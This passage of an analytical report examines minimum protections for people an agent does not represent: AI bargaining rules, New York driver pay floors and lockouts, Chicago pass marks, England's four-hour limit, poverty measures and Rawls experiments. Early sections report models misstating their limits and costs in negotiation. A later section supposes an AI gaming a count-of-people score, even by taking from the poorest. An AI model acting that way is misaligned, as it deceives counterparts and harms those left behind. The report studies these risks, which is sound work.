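A developer can protect the other party by limiting what the AI may do to them, or by making their welfare part of what the AI aims for. Return to the buyer who values a good at 100 and faces a seller whose known minimum is 40. A ban on lying would not raise the price, because the AI can truthfully say that 40 is its final offer. Suppose instead that the AI maximizes

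log(100 − p) + w · log(p − 40),

where w is the weight on the seller's gain. With a weight of 0.1 the price is about 45.5, and with a weight of 1 it is 70, an even split. Honesty matters more when the seller can make offers too, since a seller who believes that the good is worth only 50 to the buyer will ask for less.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, contains both kinds of protection. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with it, and users. Anthropic wants Claude to help them and society while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive", which is a limit. It also wants Claude to be "caring about the world", which is an aim. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent their interests. Claude therefore should not deceive a seller,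 but it need not offer 45 when the seller would take 40.

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training. The constitution also absolutely prohibits some actions, such as helping anyone make biological weapons. These prohibitions are floors in the strict sense, but they concern catastrophes and don't affect ordinary bargaining, such as over the price of a used bicycle.

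OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its rules by authority. Users and developers can override its defaults but not its root-level rules. If considerate treatment of people the model does not act for is only a default, a principal who would benefit from removing it can do so. A root-level rule would remain in force, but the model could still do only the minimum that the rule requires.

The best evidence on compliance comes from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, who had GPT-5.2 rate how honest each agent was about its own limit. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. For all five models, agents that knew both sides' limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. The two Claude models scored lowest, at 1.01 to 1.09. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7, as the seller, twice misstated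 its costs and claimed a minimum about $1 above the real one.

This suggests that models do not reliably follow rules against deception when they bargain. The evidence is limited because a single model did the rating, the goods were imaginary, and the other party was also an AI. People who haggle often overstate their costs too, and a model that learned from human writing may treat this as a normal part of bargaining.

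The same Claude models left uninformed opponents about two-thirds of the surplus. They were misleading about their limits but generous on price, so a model can violate a constraint on its conduct and still leave others far above their minimum. The generosity may reflect concern for the other party or poor bargaining. The two would look the same in these results, but poor bargaining would disappear as models improved.

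As the profit-trained agents got better prices, their honesty fell by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers, although deception was not part of the reward. In one example, a trained model's messages were almost identical to the original model's bland pleasantries, but its offers went past the other party's limit. A rule covering only the agent's messages would have missed that harm.

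## Minimum pay for app-based drivers

Uber and Lyft use software to set the pay for each trip, choose which driver gets it and sometimes decide who may log in. The companies are the principals, and the drivers are non-principals whose pay is a cost to the companies. A driver with no better job may accept very low pay, so reservation values give weak protection. New York City therefore set a legal minimum for driver pay, which took effect in February 2019. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025), which regulates the industry, an earlier study had found that 85% of drivers earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage.

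### The New York formula

The city's ordinary minimum wage does not cover these drivers, because they are independent contractors. Li, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2019), in *Regulating TNCs*, give the original formula for what a company must pay for a trip:

($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) / utilization rate,

plus a bonus for shared rides. The utilization rate is the share of drivers' logged-in time that they spend with a passenger. The amount per mile covers the car and the amount per minute pays for the driver's time. Dividing by the utilization rate makes each trip pay for the waiting that goes with it, so if drivers have a passenger only half the time, every trip must pay double.

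For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the miles came to $4.73 and the minutes to $8.61, a total of $13.34. The formula divided that total by a utilization rate of 58%, which made the minimum $23.00. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026), the rates since March 2026 have been $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute, with utilization already included. The minimum for the same trip is now $30.05.

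The city designed the original formula to give drivers $27.86 an hour before expenses and $17.22 after. It treated $17.22 as equivalent to $15 an hour for an employee, since contractors pay extra payroll taxes and get no paid leave. But the floor applies to each trip and does not guarantee an hourly amount (Konishi, Ramakrishnan and Waheed, 2023, *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City*). A driver who waits longer than average for passengers can earn less than the hourly target even if every trip pays the legal minimum.

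### How lockouts kept the minimum down

Under rules that applied until 2025, the commission calculated the industry's actual utilization rate each January. If it was at least 53%, the pay formula used 58% for the next year. Otherwise, the formula used the actual rate. A fall from 53% to 52.9% would therefore have raised minimum pay by nearly 10%. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) puts the actual rate at 53.3% for the year ending in April 2024.

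The companies could raise the rate by keeping idle drivers off the apps, a practice known as a lockout. Suppose drivers have a passenger for 520 of every 1,000 hours they are logged in, and a trip is worth $16 before the adjustment for utilization.

| | Logged-in hours | Hours with a passenger | Actual rate | Rate in the formula | Minimum for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockouts | 1,000 | 520 | 52% | 52% | $30.77 |
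| 20 idle hours locked out | 980 | 520 | 53.1% | 58% | $27.59 |

Locking out 2% of the hours lowers the next year's minimum by about 10%, although passengers take just as many trips. It also leaves drivers short of the hourly target. If companies pay exactly the minimum on every trip, average pay per logged-in hour equals the target multiplied by the actual utilization rate and divided by the rate in the formula. With an actual rate of 53% and a formula rate of 58%, average pay is 91% of the target.

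The commission had expected companies to keep drivers busier mainly by taking on fewer new ones, and at first they did. *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020) describes how Uber and Lyft stopped adding drivers soon after the floor took effect, then began limiting drivers' access to the apps at quiet times. According to the commission, the companies later took on more drivers than they had trips for, and in 2024 they restricted access again, including for drivers in the middle of a shift.

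Uber disputes that account. In its submission to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Public Hearing Comments* (2025), it argued that the utilization rule had made the restrictions necessary. It noted that the commission's own staff had predicted in October 2022 that companies would limit access to stay above 53%. It also said it had kept a waitlist for new drivers since January 2024. At a hearing in February 2025, the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025) replied that nothing in its rules required lockouts: "This was their choice." Both statements can be true, because the rule left the choice to the companies but rewarded them for locking drivers out.

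Some drivers told the city they had lost nearly half their income, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *NYC Is Trying to End Uber, Lyft Driver Lockouts* (2025) put drivers' missed pay in the millions of dollars. Yet median weekly earnings before expenses were $1,100 to $1,400 in the year to January 2026, in line with levels since 2021. The median could easily stay the same if only a minority of drivers lost heavily, or if the losses lasted only a few months.

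Lockouts may even help the drivers who remain. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) simulated a market with a moderate minimum wage and found that lockouts raised drivers' income by 15%, to about €14.20 an hour. Without lockouts, the simulated platforms kept fares low to discourage new drivers from joining, because they would have to subsidize them. Lockouts let the platforms charge higher fares without attracting those drivers. This result comes from a model, and drivers who cannot log in do not share in the hourly gain.

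### What the city changed

Since August 2025, the formula has used fixed rates of 53.3% for time and 68.5% for distance. The distance rate is higher because drivers have a passenger for a larger share of their miles than of their minutes. The commission took both figures from the last twelve months without lockouts. It can now change them only through a public rulemaking, so a lockout no longer automatically saves the companies money the following year.

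The new rules also restrict lockouts directly. A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before blocking access for a day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must allow access for the next 16 hours, except in cases such as misconduct or excessive cancellations. Each violation carries a $500 fine. Uber objected that drivers could stay logged in without intending to take trips, which would lower utilization and might lead to another pay rise. One driver who commented on the proposal feared that companies would give existing drivers notice and bring in new ones from the waitlist. The commission notes that the rules "do not mandate platform access".

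The companies did win a smaller increase. The commission had left out what a car is worth after its loan is paid off. After the companies objected, it added trade-in values of $7,200 for petrol cars and $10,800 for electric ones. The final rates were about 5% above those of 2024, compared with the 6.1% increase that Bloomberg Law reported for the original proposal.

The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* show that in August 2025 the rate per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241 while the rate per minute rose from $0.605 to $0.659. The minimum for the 7.5-mile trip rose slightly, from $28.76 to $29.07, but the minimum fell for any trip averaging more than about 19 miles per hour. In comments on the Commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025), a driver complained that this was not really a 5% increase.

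Fixed rates also give drivers less protection when there are too many of them for the available trips. If drivers' actual utilization fell from 53.3% to 45%, the time part of their minimum hourly pay would fall by 16% and stay there until the commission changed the rule. The old formula would have made up for the extra waiting the following year, but it also created an incentive to lock drivers out, which the city removed by fixing the rates.

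### California's guarantee

California's guaranteed minimum excludes time spent waiting for a request. Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020 after a campaign financed by Uber, Lyft and other app companies, guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage for engaged time, plus 30 cents per engaged mile, adjusted for inflation. Engaged time runs from when a driver accepts a request to when the trip or delivery ends, so it includes the drive to the pickup point.

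The table assumes that the minimum wage is $15, which makes the guarantee $18 per engaged hour, and that a driver covers 20 miles in each engaged hour and parks while waiting. It shows guaranteed pay after car expenses for each hour logged in. The last column uses expenses of 62 cents a mile, which a study funded by Uber estimated for New York, where costs are probably higher.

| Share of time engaged | If a mile costs 30 cents | If a mile costs 62 cents |
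|---|---|---|
| 100% | $18.00 | $11.60 |
| 83% | $15.00 | $9.67 |
| 67% | $12.00 | $7.73 |
| 50% | $9.00 | $5.80 |

A driver has to be engaged five-sixths of the time for the guarantee to match the minimum wage, even if 30 cents covers the full cost of a mile. The company can add drivers to shorten passengers' waits without owing anything for the extra hours drivers spend waiting. New York's formula at least makes the companies pay for a typical amount of waiting.

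California also checks the total over a pay period of up to two weeks, and bonuses count towards it. Well-paid trips can therefore make up for badly paid ones, just as very safe chatbot answers can make up for unsafe ones under a limit on average harm. New York checks each trip, but Uber still counts on-trip incentives towards the minimum there. Tips, tolls and referral bonuses don't count. An incentive that only brings a trip up to the minimum gives the driver no more than the law already requires.

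Estimates of California drivers' pay vary with who produced them and what they counted. In 2019 Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that the guarantee was worth $5.64 an hour after unpaid waiting, expenses and missing benefits. A 2020 report by the economist Christopher Thornberg, funded by Lyft, was much more favourable. In 2022 the research group PolicyLink, working with the drivers' organization Rideshare Drivers United, looked at what a group of drivers actually earned rather than the legal minimum, and estimated median net earnings of $6.20 an hour. Companies also often quote earnings per engaged hour before expenses. A driver who makes $30 per engaged hour but is engaged half the time makes $15 for each hour logged in, before expenses.

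New York has a similar dispute over expenses. HR&A Advisors' *New York City Uber Driver Earnings and Expenses Study* (2024), which Uber paid for, estimated that full-time drivers earned $72,839 a year and kept about $52,900 after expenses. The study put expenses at 62 cents a mile. The city's consultant put them at 85 cents, which would leave the same driver about $45,300. Part of the gap arises because HR&A left out vehicle licensing and registration. Uber criticized the city's survey because only about 5% of drivers gave usable answers and those working over 40 hours a week were overrepresented.

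### How close pay stays to the minimum

Actual pay varied more than in the 100-unit example, where every trip would pay exactly the minimum. Koustas and colleagues analysed nearly 500 million trips and found that before the floor existed, about half already paid at least what it would later require. Companies presumably paid more on those trips because drivers could otherwise have stayed home or switched to another app. The floor mattered for the other half. Companies met the minimum on 96% of trips in February 2019 and 99% for the rest of the year.

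Between June 2018 and June 2019, average pay per trip rose from $14.87 to $16.20, and pay per logged-in hour rose from $28.27 to $30.75, excluding tips. The increase per trip was largest, at 15%, on weekdays between the rush hours, when pay had been lowest. Average hourly pay in June 2019 was about 10% above the $27.86 target. These increases may also reflect the city's cap on vehicle licences and a new congestion charge, since Koustas and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of the three policies.

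Later evidence also shows some pay above the minimum. In a study for the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, Konishi and colleagues compared actual pay with the minimum on about 50 million trips between 2019 and 2022. The median trip paid more than the minimum, although some trips illegally paid less. The data did not distinguish ordinary trips from luxury services such as Uber Black, so the researchers could not tell how much of the extra pay came from better-paid types of work.

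HR&A found that Uber drivers made $32.30 an hour from trips in the year to April 2024, plus $3.12 in bonuses and $0.43 in tips. As a rough comparison, a driver doing only 7.5-mile, half-hour trips at the 2024 minimum, with a passenger 53.3% of the time, would have made about $29.50. Average trip pay was therefore perhaps $2.80 an hour, or 9%, above the minimum, and bonuses added slightly more than that. The middle half of drivers earned between $30.70 and $41.17 an hour in total, but that spread is weak evidence of whether trip pay clusters near the minimum. Even if every trip paid exactly the minimum, hourly earnings would vary because some drivers wait longer than others.

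Drivers and companies shared the growth in fares. According to Konishi and colleagues, the companies' share of fares rose from 9% in February 2019 to 20.7% in April 2022. February 2019 is a poor starting point, since fares were unusually low shortly before Uber and Lyft went public. By October 2019 the companies' share was already 16.1%. From then until April 2022, the average fare rose by $4.61 and average driver pay by $2.83, so drivers received about 61% of the increase. Longer trips may explain part of the rise in driver pay, because the formula pays more for them.

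Research on ordinary minimum wages finds that pay clusters near the minimum, but that some higher wages rise too. In a 2019 study of 138 state increases in the United States, Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer found that jobs below the new minimum disappeared and a similar number appeared at or just above it. Wages also rose for jobs paying up to about $3 an hour more than the minimum, and these spillovers made up roughly 40% of the total wage gain. David Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith warned in 2016 that errors in reported wages can make spillovers look larger than they are.

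One likely reason for spillovers is that employers want to preserve differences in pay between experienced and new workers. In the 2019 study, the spillovers went mainly to people who already had jobs. An app that prices each trip separately has less need to preserve these differences, so spillovers may be weaker for drivers. Competition between apps for the same drivers can still raise pay, but it helps least at quiet times, when the companies have more drivers than they need.

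### Hours, records and people left out

Lockouts worked because the formula counted only the time drivers were logged in. A driver waiting in a rented car for access was working in every ordinary sense, but that wait didn't add to the waiting time the companies had to pay for. The commission now requires the companies to report when and why a driver becomes unavailable, with "supply management" as one of the reasons, so it can see when lockouts happen.

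The effects of a minimum also depend on whether the regulator measures waiting by company or across the industry. New York's formula uses one utilization rate for the whole industry, so when Lyft keeps its drivers busy, Uber shares the benefit. A locked-out driver can also switch to the other app and lower utilization there, which gives that company a reason to lock drivers out too. Separate rates would make each company bear the cost of its own idle drivers. But Li and colleagues report that Lyft opposed the original rule because Uber's greater size gave it a higher utilization rate, and with separate rates Uber would owe less for the same trip.

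The city can use trip records to check compliance in a way that outsiders cannot. The public data that Konishi and colleagues used did not identify drivers, so they could not calculate anyone's hourly or weekly pay. Uber also complained that the city released materials from its expense survey only hours before comments were due, so for nearly all of the month-long comment period companies could not check the figures behind a rule that would raise their costs. The commission then gave them another month to comment.

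A floor also needs regular revision. New York raises its rates with consumer prices each year, and the minimum for the 7.5-mile trip has grown by 31% since 2019. Yellow-taxi meter rates, which the same commission controls, have gone up only once in 14 years, in 2022. Khalifeh (2026), in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*, reports that taxi drivers' operating costs have risen by about 16% since then. Automatic indexing is not enough when the work changes. Drivers moved to larger cars, electric cars and rentals, and the formula included those costs only after a new study. Indexing to prices also doesn't entitle drivers to a share of growth in the companies' revenue. Konishi and colleagues recommended that driver pay rise in proportion to fares, which would work like a share rule.

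Tips can matter more in food delivery, where they make up a larger part of pay, but an app's design affects how many people leave them. Khafagy (2026), in *NYC Delivery Workers Earned $104M Extra in Tips Under New City Law*, reports a city estimate that enforcing tip-transparency rules brought delivery workers an average of about $2,287 more. Without such rules, a company that must meet a floor on base pay could recover part of the cost by making tipping harder.

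Minimum pay per trip does not help drivers whom a company removes from its app. *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) found the same problem among New York's delivery workers, whose separate pay law raised wages but did not stop companies from deactivating their accounts. The city has since passed a law limiting the removal of ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft sued to block it, arguing that it would force them to keep drivers who endanger passengers (BNN Bloomberg, *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law*, 2026). Even if the law survives, it protects only people who already drive for the companies, not those still on a waitlist.

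## Pass marks in schools and time limits in hospitals

New York checks every trip against its minimum, but governments often judge schools and hospitals by how many people reach a standard. That number then becomes the objective, and helping someone who is unlikely to reach the standard barely raises it.

### Who gained from a pass mark in Chicago

The No Child Left Behind Act, a US law that took effect in 2002, rated schools largely by the share of pupils who scored "proficient" or higher in reading and mathematics. Chicago's school district had introduced a similar scheme in 1996. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, used both reforms to find out which pupils gained.

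They compared fifth graders who took a test when the results mattered a lot for schools with fifth graders who had taken the same test earlier, when less depended on the results. They used pupils' previous scores to compare children who had started from similar levels.

After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the range scored noticeably higher in both subjects, but the weakest pupils did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The pass mark differed between grades and years, and teachers seem to have shifted their attention towards whichever pupils were near the current one. Comparing one year's pupils with another's cannot rule out other changes in the schools as the cause, but such changes are unlikely to have produced the same pattern twice, six years apart.

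An example shows why effort goes to pupils just below the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60, each pupil's score varies around their usual level with a standard deviation of 5, and extra help raises any pupil's usual level by 4 points.

| Usual score | Chance of passing without help | Chance with help | Extra passes per 100 pupils helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1 |
| 52 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 16 |
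| 58 | 34.5% | 65.5% | 31 |
| 65 | 84.1% | 96.4% | 12 |
| 75 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0 |

All the pupils improve by the same amount when helped, but a school that wants more passes should help those at 58 first. The pupils at 45 would probably still fail, and those at 75 would pass without help.

### The four-hour limit in English emergency departments

In 2004 the British government began requiring English hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the target to 95% in 2010. Managers who kept missing the target risked their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed it in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who stayed more than four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average patient.

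Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. Departures peaked sharply just before four hours, and so did the proportion of patients whom doctors admitted to a ward. Departures at a major American hospital had no such peak.

Hospitals sometimes met the limit in ways that did little for patients. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects examples from the target's early years. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for each emergency patient they admitted, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In 2004/05, hospitals reported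 that 96% of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had.

Other targets in England's National Health Service (NHS) had similar effects. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under an eight-minute limit. An eye service in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision as a result, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006).

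Bevan and Hood point out that a target can also give an organization that already exceeds it a reason to let its performance slip. They found some evidence of this among ambulance services, which aimed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes but not to do better. Some had allegedly moved depots from rural areas to towns, which would have helped them meet the overall target but made people in the countryside wait longer.

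Even so, the reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. England also set limits on waits for planned hospital treatment. By March 2003 it reported almost no patients waiting more than a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. None of those three put the same pressure on managers. Nobody systematically audited the English figures, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real, but they thought nobody would want to return to the service as it was before the targets.

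### Whether the limit helped patients

The limit applied to every hospital in England, and there were no systematic records of waits from before 2004. Gruber and colleagues therefore used a bunching estimate, which works out from the shape of the data what would have happened without the limit:

1. They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval after arrival.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the intervals that the limit was unlikely to affect, those before 3 hours and after 6 hours 40 minutes.
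3. They used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left in each interval between those times if there had been no limit. They had chosen the later boundary so that the extra departures before four hours matched the missing ones after it.

By this estimate, the limit shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range. Those who left before four hours only because of the limit saved an average of 59 minutes.

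Measuring the effect on treatment also requires adjusting for the fact that patients who stay longer are usually more likely to need admission to a ward. Suppose that without the limit, doctors would admit 30% of patients who leave between three and four hours and 50% of those who leave later. With the limit, a quarter of the patients leaving between three and four hours are people who would otherwise have left later. If doctors treated everyone as before, they would admit 35% of all patients leaving in that hour (three-quarters of 30% plus a quarter of 50%). If they actually admit 40%, the limit has caused the extra 5 percentage points.

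In the real data, the limit raised admissions by 4.6 percentage points. The extra patients received little treatment on the wards, so doctors had probably admitted many of them just to meet the limit. Total costs over 30 days rose by about 5%. But the share of patients who died within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, and deaths within a year fell by about 3%. Gruber and colleagues calculate that in 2012/13 about 17,800 patients survived for at least 30 days because of the limit.

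They put the cost at $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming that the benefit lasted one year and brought no later costs. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, describes this as broadly in line with the £20,000 to £30,000 per year of life in good health that the health service routinely pays for treatments.

Faster care, rather than extra admissions, seems to explain the lower death rate. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most, although admissions for those diagnoses had not risen more than for others. When wards were crowded, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about the same amount. The largest falls were for conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where quick treatment matters. Deaths from cancer, which an hour's delay should hardly affect, did not change significantly.

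The estimate depends on two main assumptions. One is that the patients staff hurried were typical of those who would have stayed beyond four hours. Their ages and the proportion arriving by ambulance were consistent with this, though their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the estimated benefit too low. The other is that hospitals did not speed up their care by delaying patients who would have left within three hours. When many patients were close to the limit, new arrivals with long expected stays waited longer, but the researchers found no such effect on those with short expected stays.

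The study also compares the limit with an alternative in which hospitals lose the incentive but keep the same staff and computer systems. In that comparison, the limit left patients better off than no limit would have, even though it distorted doctors' decisions. The study does not measure how much better or worse the service was than before 2004.

The limit helped the sickest patients, while Chicago's pass mark did little for the weakest pupils. One likely reason is that every patient starts with the full time allowed, so staff can get almost anyone out in time, whereas some pupils start the year far below the pass mark. A target of 95% also lets a hospital miss the limit for only 5% of patients. Staff also had little opportunity to pick the easiest cases, because typically only three or four patients were nearing the limit at once.

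Once a patient has stayed more than four hours, however, the count is the same whether they leave ten minutes later or stay all night. This matters more when many patients pass the limit. The share who left within four hours fell after 2011, and by December 2021 it was only about 60% in major emergency departments.

The formal standard is still 95%, but in October 2025 NHS England, the body that runs the health service, set an interim goal of 82% by March 2027. In *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026), NHS England announced that more people than ever had left accident and emergency departments (A&Es) within four hours. A count like this can rise simply because more people come. If 80 of 100 patients leave in time one year and 86 of 110 do so the next, the count rises but the share falls. Lister (2026), in *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short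 of demand*, called the improvement that NHS England publicized in November very small. The National Audit Office, in *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, reached the conclusion in its title. The Health Foundation's *Urgent and emergency care already experiencing record demand ahead of difficult winter* (2026) also describes growing pressure on hospitals.

### Counting people or adding up shortfalls

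Economists who study poverty have long known that counting people below a line ignores how far below it they are. In 1984 James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of measures that can take this into account. If the line is z, person i has yᵢ, and the population is N, then

P = (1/N) · Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α,

where the sum covers only people below the line. With α = 0, everyone below the line adds 1 to the sum, so P is the proportion of people who are poor. With α = 1, P is the average shortfall as a fraction of the line, counting people above the line as having none. With α = 2, P averages the squared shortfalls, so large ones count for much more.

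Suppose two people have 2 and 9 units, the line is 10, and there is one unit to give away. A lower score is better on every measure.

| Plan | Holdings | Proportion below the line | Average shortfall | Average squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 and 9 | 100% | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Give the unit to the person with 9 | 2 and 10 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.320 |
| Give the unit to the person with 2 | 3 and 9 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.250 |
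| Take a unit from the person with 2 and give it to the person with 9 | 1 and 10 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.405 |

Someone who wants fewer people below the line should help the person with 9. The average shortfall falls by the same amount whoever gets the unit. The squared shortfall falls 15 times as much if the person with 2 gets it. The last row shows a worse problem with counting people, since taking from the poorest can improve the score.

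The average shortfall, like a floor on average welfare, favours whoever takes the fewest resources to help. The squared shortfall still gives priority to the person with 2 unless a unit of resources helps them less than about a sixteenth as much as it helps the person with 9.

Counting how many people reach the minimum is sometimes the right choice. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, with only 40 units available. If everyone gets four units, everyone dies. Giving five units each to eight people saves eight lives. Minimizing the squared shortfall would lead to the equal split, so that measure is better suited to needs where falling short of the minimum still leaves people with some benefit, such as income or education.

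Shortfalls are also harder to measure. An inspector who counts people needs to know only which side of the line each person is on, but one who calculates shortfalls needs an accurate figure for everyone below it. Squaring the shortfalls also magnifies mistakes. If the line is at 10 units and a clerk records someone with 9 as having none, their squared shortfall is recorded as 100 instead of 1.

All three measures are zero once both people have 10, so they give no reason to prefer a plan that leaves each person with 50. Requiring any of them to be zero is the same as setting a floor of 10 for each person.

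### An AI scored on how many people meet a standard

Neither the Chicago study nor the hospital study involved AI, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. Suppose nine people have 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 units, the welfare standard is 10, and an AI has 12 units to give out. If its score is the number of people who meet the standard, it gets the highest score by spending 10 units to bring the four people with 6 to 9 up to the standard. The other 2 units are too few to bring anyone else up to it, so letting its principal keep them doesn't lower the score.

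If the AI could also take things from people, it could bring a fifth person up to the standard by taking everything from the two poorest people, which would give it 5 units for the person with 5. An AI minimizing squared shortfalls would instead raise the five poorest people to 5.4 units each. None of them would then meet the standard, so a government that reported only how many people met it would see no benefit.

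Better predictions would probably worsen the concentration of effort. In the pass-mark example, if an AI could predict each pupil's score with a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 5, helping 100 pupils who usually score 58 would produce about 95 extra passes instead of 31. For pupils who usually score 52, the number would fall from 16 to almost none. An AI choosing among millions of people would also have far more chances to pick the easiest cases than doctors choosing among three or four patients. The benefits of the four-hour limit are therefore weak evidence that a similar target would work as well for an AI.

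Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits and more uncertainty about how the government will assess performance. A regulator could create that uncertainty for an AI by keeping the line secret. If the line were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, someone with 2 units would have an 80% chance of being below it, and someone with 9 would have a 10% chance. One more unit would reduce either person's chance by 10 percentage points. The expected number of people below the line would then be proportional to their total shortfall from 10, so the AI would gain nothing by favouring those near 10.

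## Experiments in which people choose a guaranteed minimum

Leaving people at a minimum wrongs them only if they have a claim to more, and there is evidence that many people would settle for a minimum themselves. In laboratory experiments, groups had to choose a rule for dividing income before anyone knew who would be rich or poor. Most groups chose a guaranteed minimum with no limit on income above it.

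The experiments grew out of a disagreement between the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. Both thought people could find fair rules by imagining that they had to choose them without knowing their own place in society, a condition Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi argued that people would then maximize average welfare. Rawls argued that they would choose the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. For incomes, this means making the lowest income as high as it can be.

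### Four principles for dividing income

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In most of them, participants first practised on sets of four income distributions, such as this one:

| Distribution | Average | Low class | Medium-low class | Medium class | Medium-high class | High class |
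|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,800 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $17,000 |
| 2 | $19,200 | $12,500 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| 3 | $23,550 | $8,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 4 | $20,900 | $11,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $26,000 |

The averages allow for the number of people in each class, which participants did not know. They chose among four principles:

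- The highest possible floor, which is Rawls's principle, leads to distribution 1.
- The highest average, which stands in for Harsanyi's, leads to distribution 3.
- The highest average with a floor depends on the floor that participants name, and a floor of $10,000 rules out distribution 3 and leads to distribution 4.
- The highest average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom also leads to distribution 4 if the limit is $15,000.

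Each participant then drew a slip from a bag to find out their income class, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. Someone who had chosen distribution 4 got between $1.10 and $2.60.

Next, the group had to agree on one principle for a larger payment, without seeing the distributions it would apply to. Members could propose their own principles. They talked for about 25 minutes on average, then voted by secret ballot. Most experiments required a unanimous vote. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

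Of the 88 groups that had to choose, 81 did. The other seven were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly cut off discussion after five minutes. The last column of the table gives the first choices of 414 participants at the start of the experiment.

| Principle | Groups that chose it | Share of groups | Individuals who ranked it first at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average with a floor | 63 | 78% | 57% |
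| Highest average | 10 | 12% | 20% |
| Highest average with a limit on the gap | 7 | 9% | 13% |
| Highest floor | 1 | 1% | 10% |

Participants wanted a floor so that nobody would starve and poor people would have a chance to improve their lives. They disliked a ceiling because it might discourage work and because some of them hoped to earn a lot. One participant wanted to be rich but did not want to feel that other people were hungry.

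The agreement was partly a compromise. Only 20 of the 76 groups that reached a unanimous decision consisted entirely of people who personally liked the chosen principle best. Still, the result held when Frohlich and Oppenheimer widened the range of incomes, presented the payments as losses or removed every mention of justice.

In *Principles of Distributive Justice*, Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) report that nine of the 12 Polish groups that reached a decision chose a floor, two chose a limit on the gap and one chose the highest average. In individual rankings too, the principle with a floor came first and Rawls's came last. Poland had a communist government at the time of the experiments, so the preference for a floor does not seem peculiar to capitalist countries. But all the participants were university students, who probably did not expect to be poor.

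### How high the groups set the floor

The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. Among 61 groups that named a figure, the floor ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, with a mean of $12,169. Half of the floors were between $10,000 and $13,000, and the most common was $10,000, roughly the poverty line at the time. The mean was between $10,000 and $11,300 at each of the three North American universities and $19,733 in Warsaw.

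Participants' attitudes to redistribution explained 44% of the variation between groups, and adding their location raised this to 57%. The level of the floor therefore depended on who was in the group, although the choice of a floor was fairly independent of this.

Two groups in Maryland tied the floor to the average income rather than naming a figure, so that the floor would rise as society got richer.

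In a later American study, *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, 94 groups of five set floors between $0 and $50,000, with a mean of $27,074. According to the study's appendix, groups with a majority of women set the floor about $3,600 higher than other mixed groups under majority rule, but hardly any higher when the vote had to be unanimous. The level of a floor for an AI would probably depend in similar ways on who sets it.

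### Experiments that favour the worst-off

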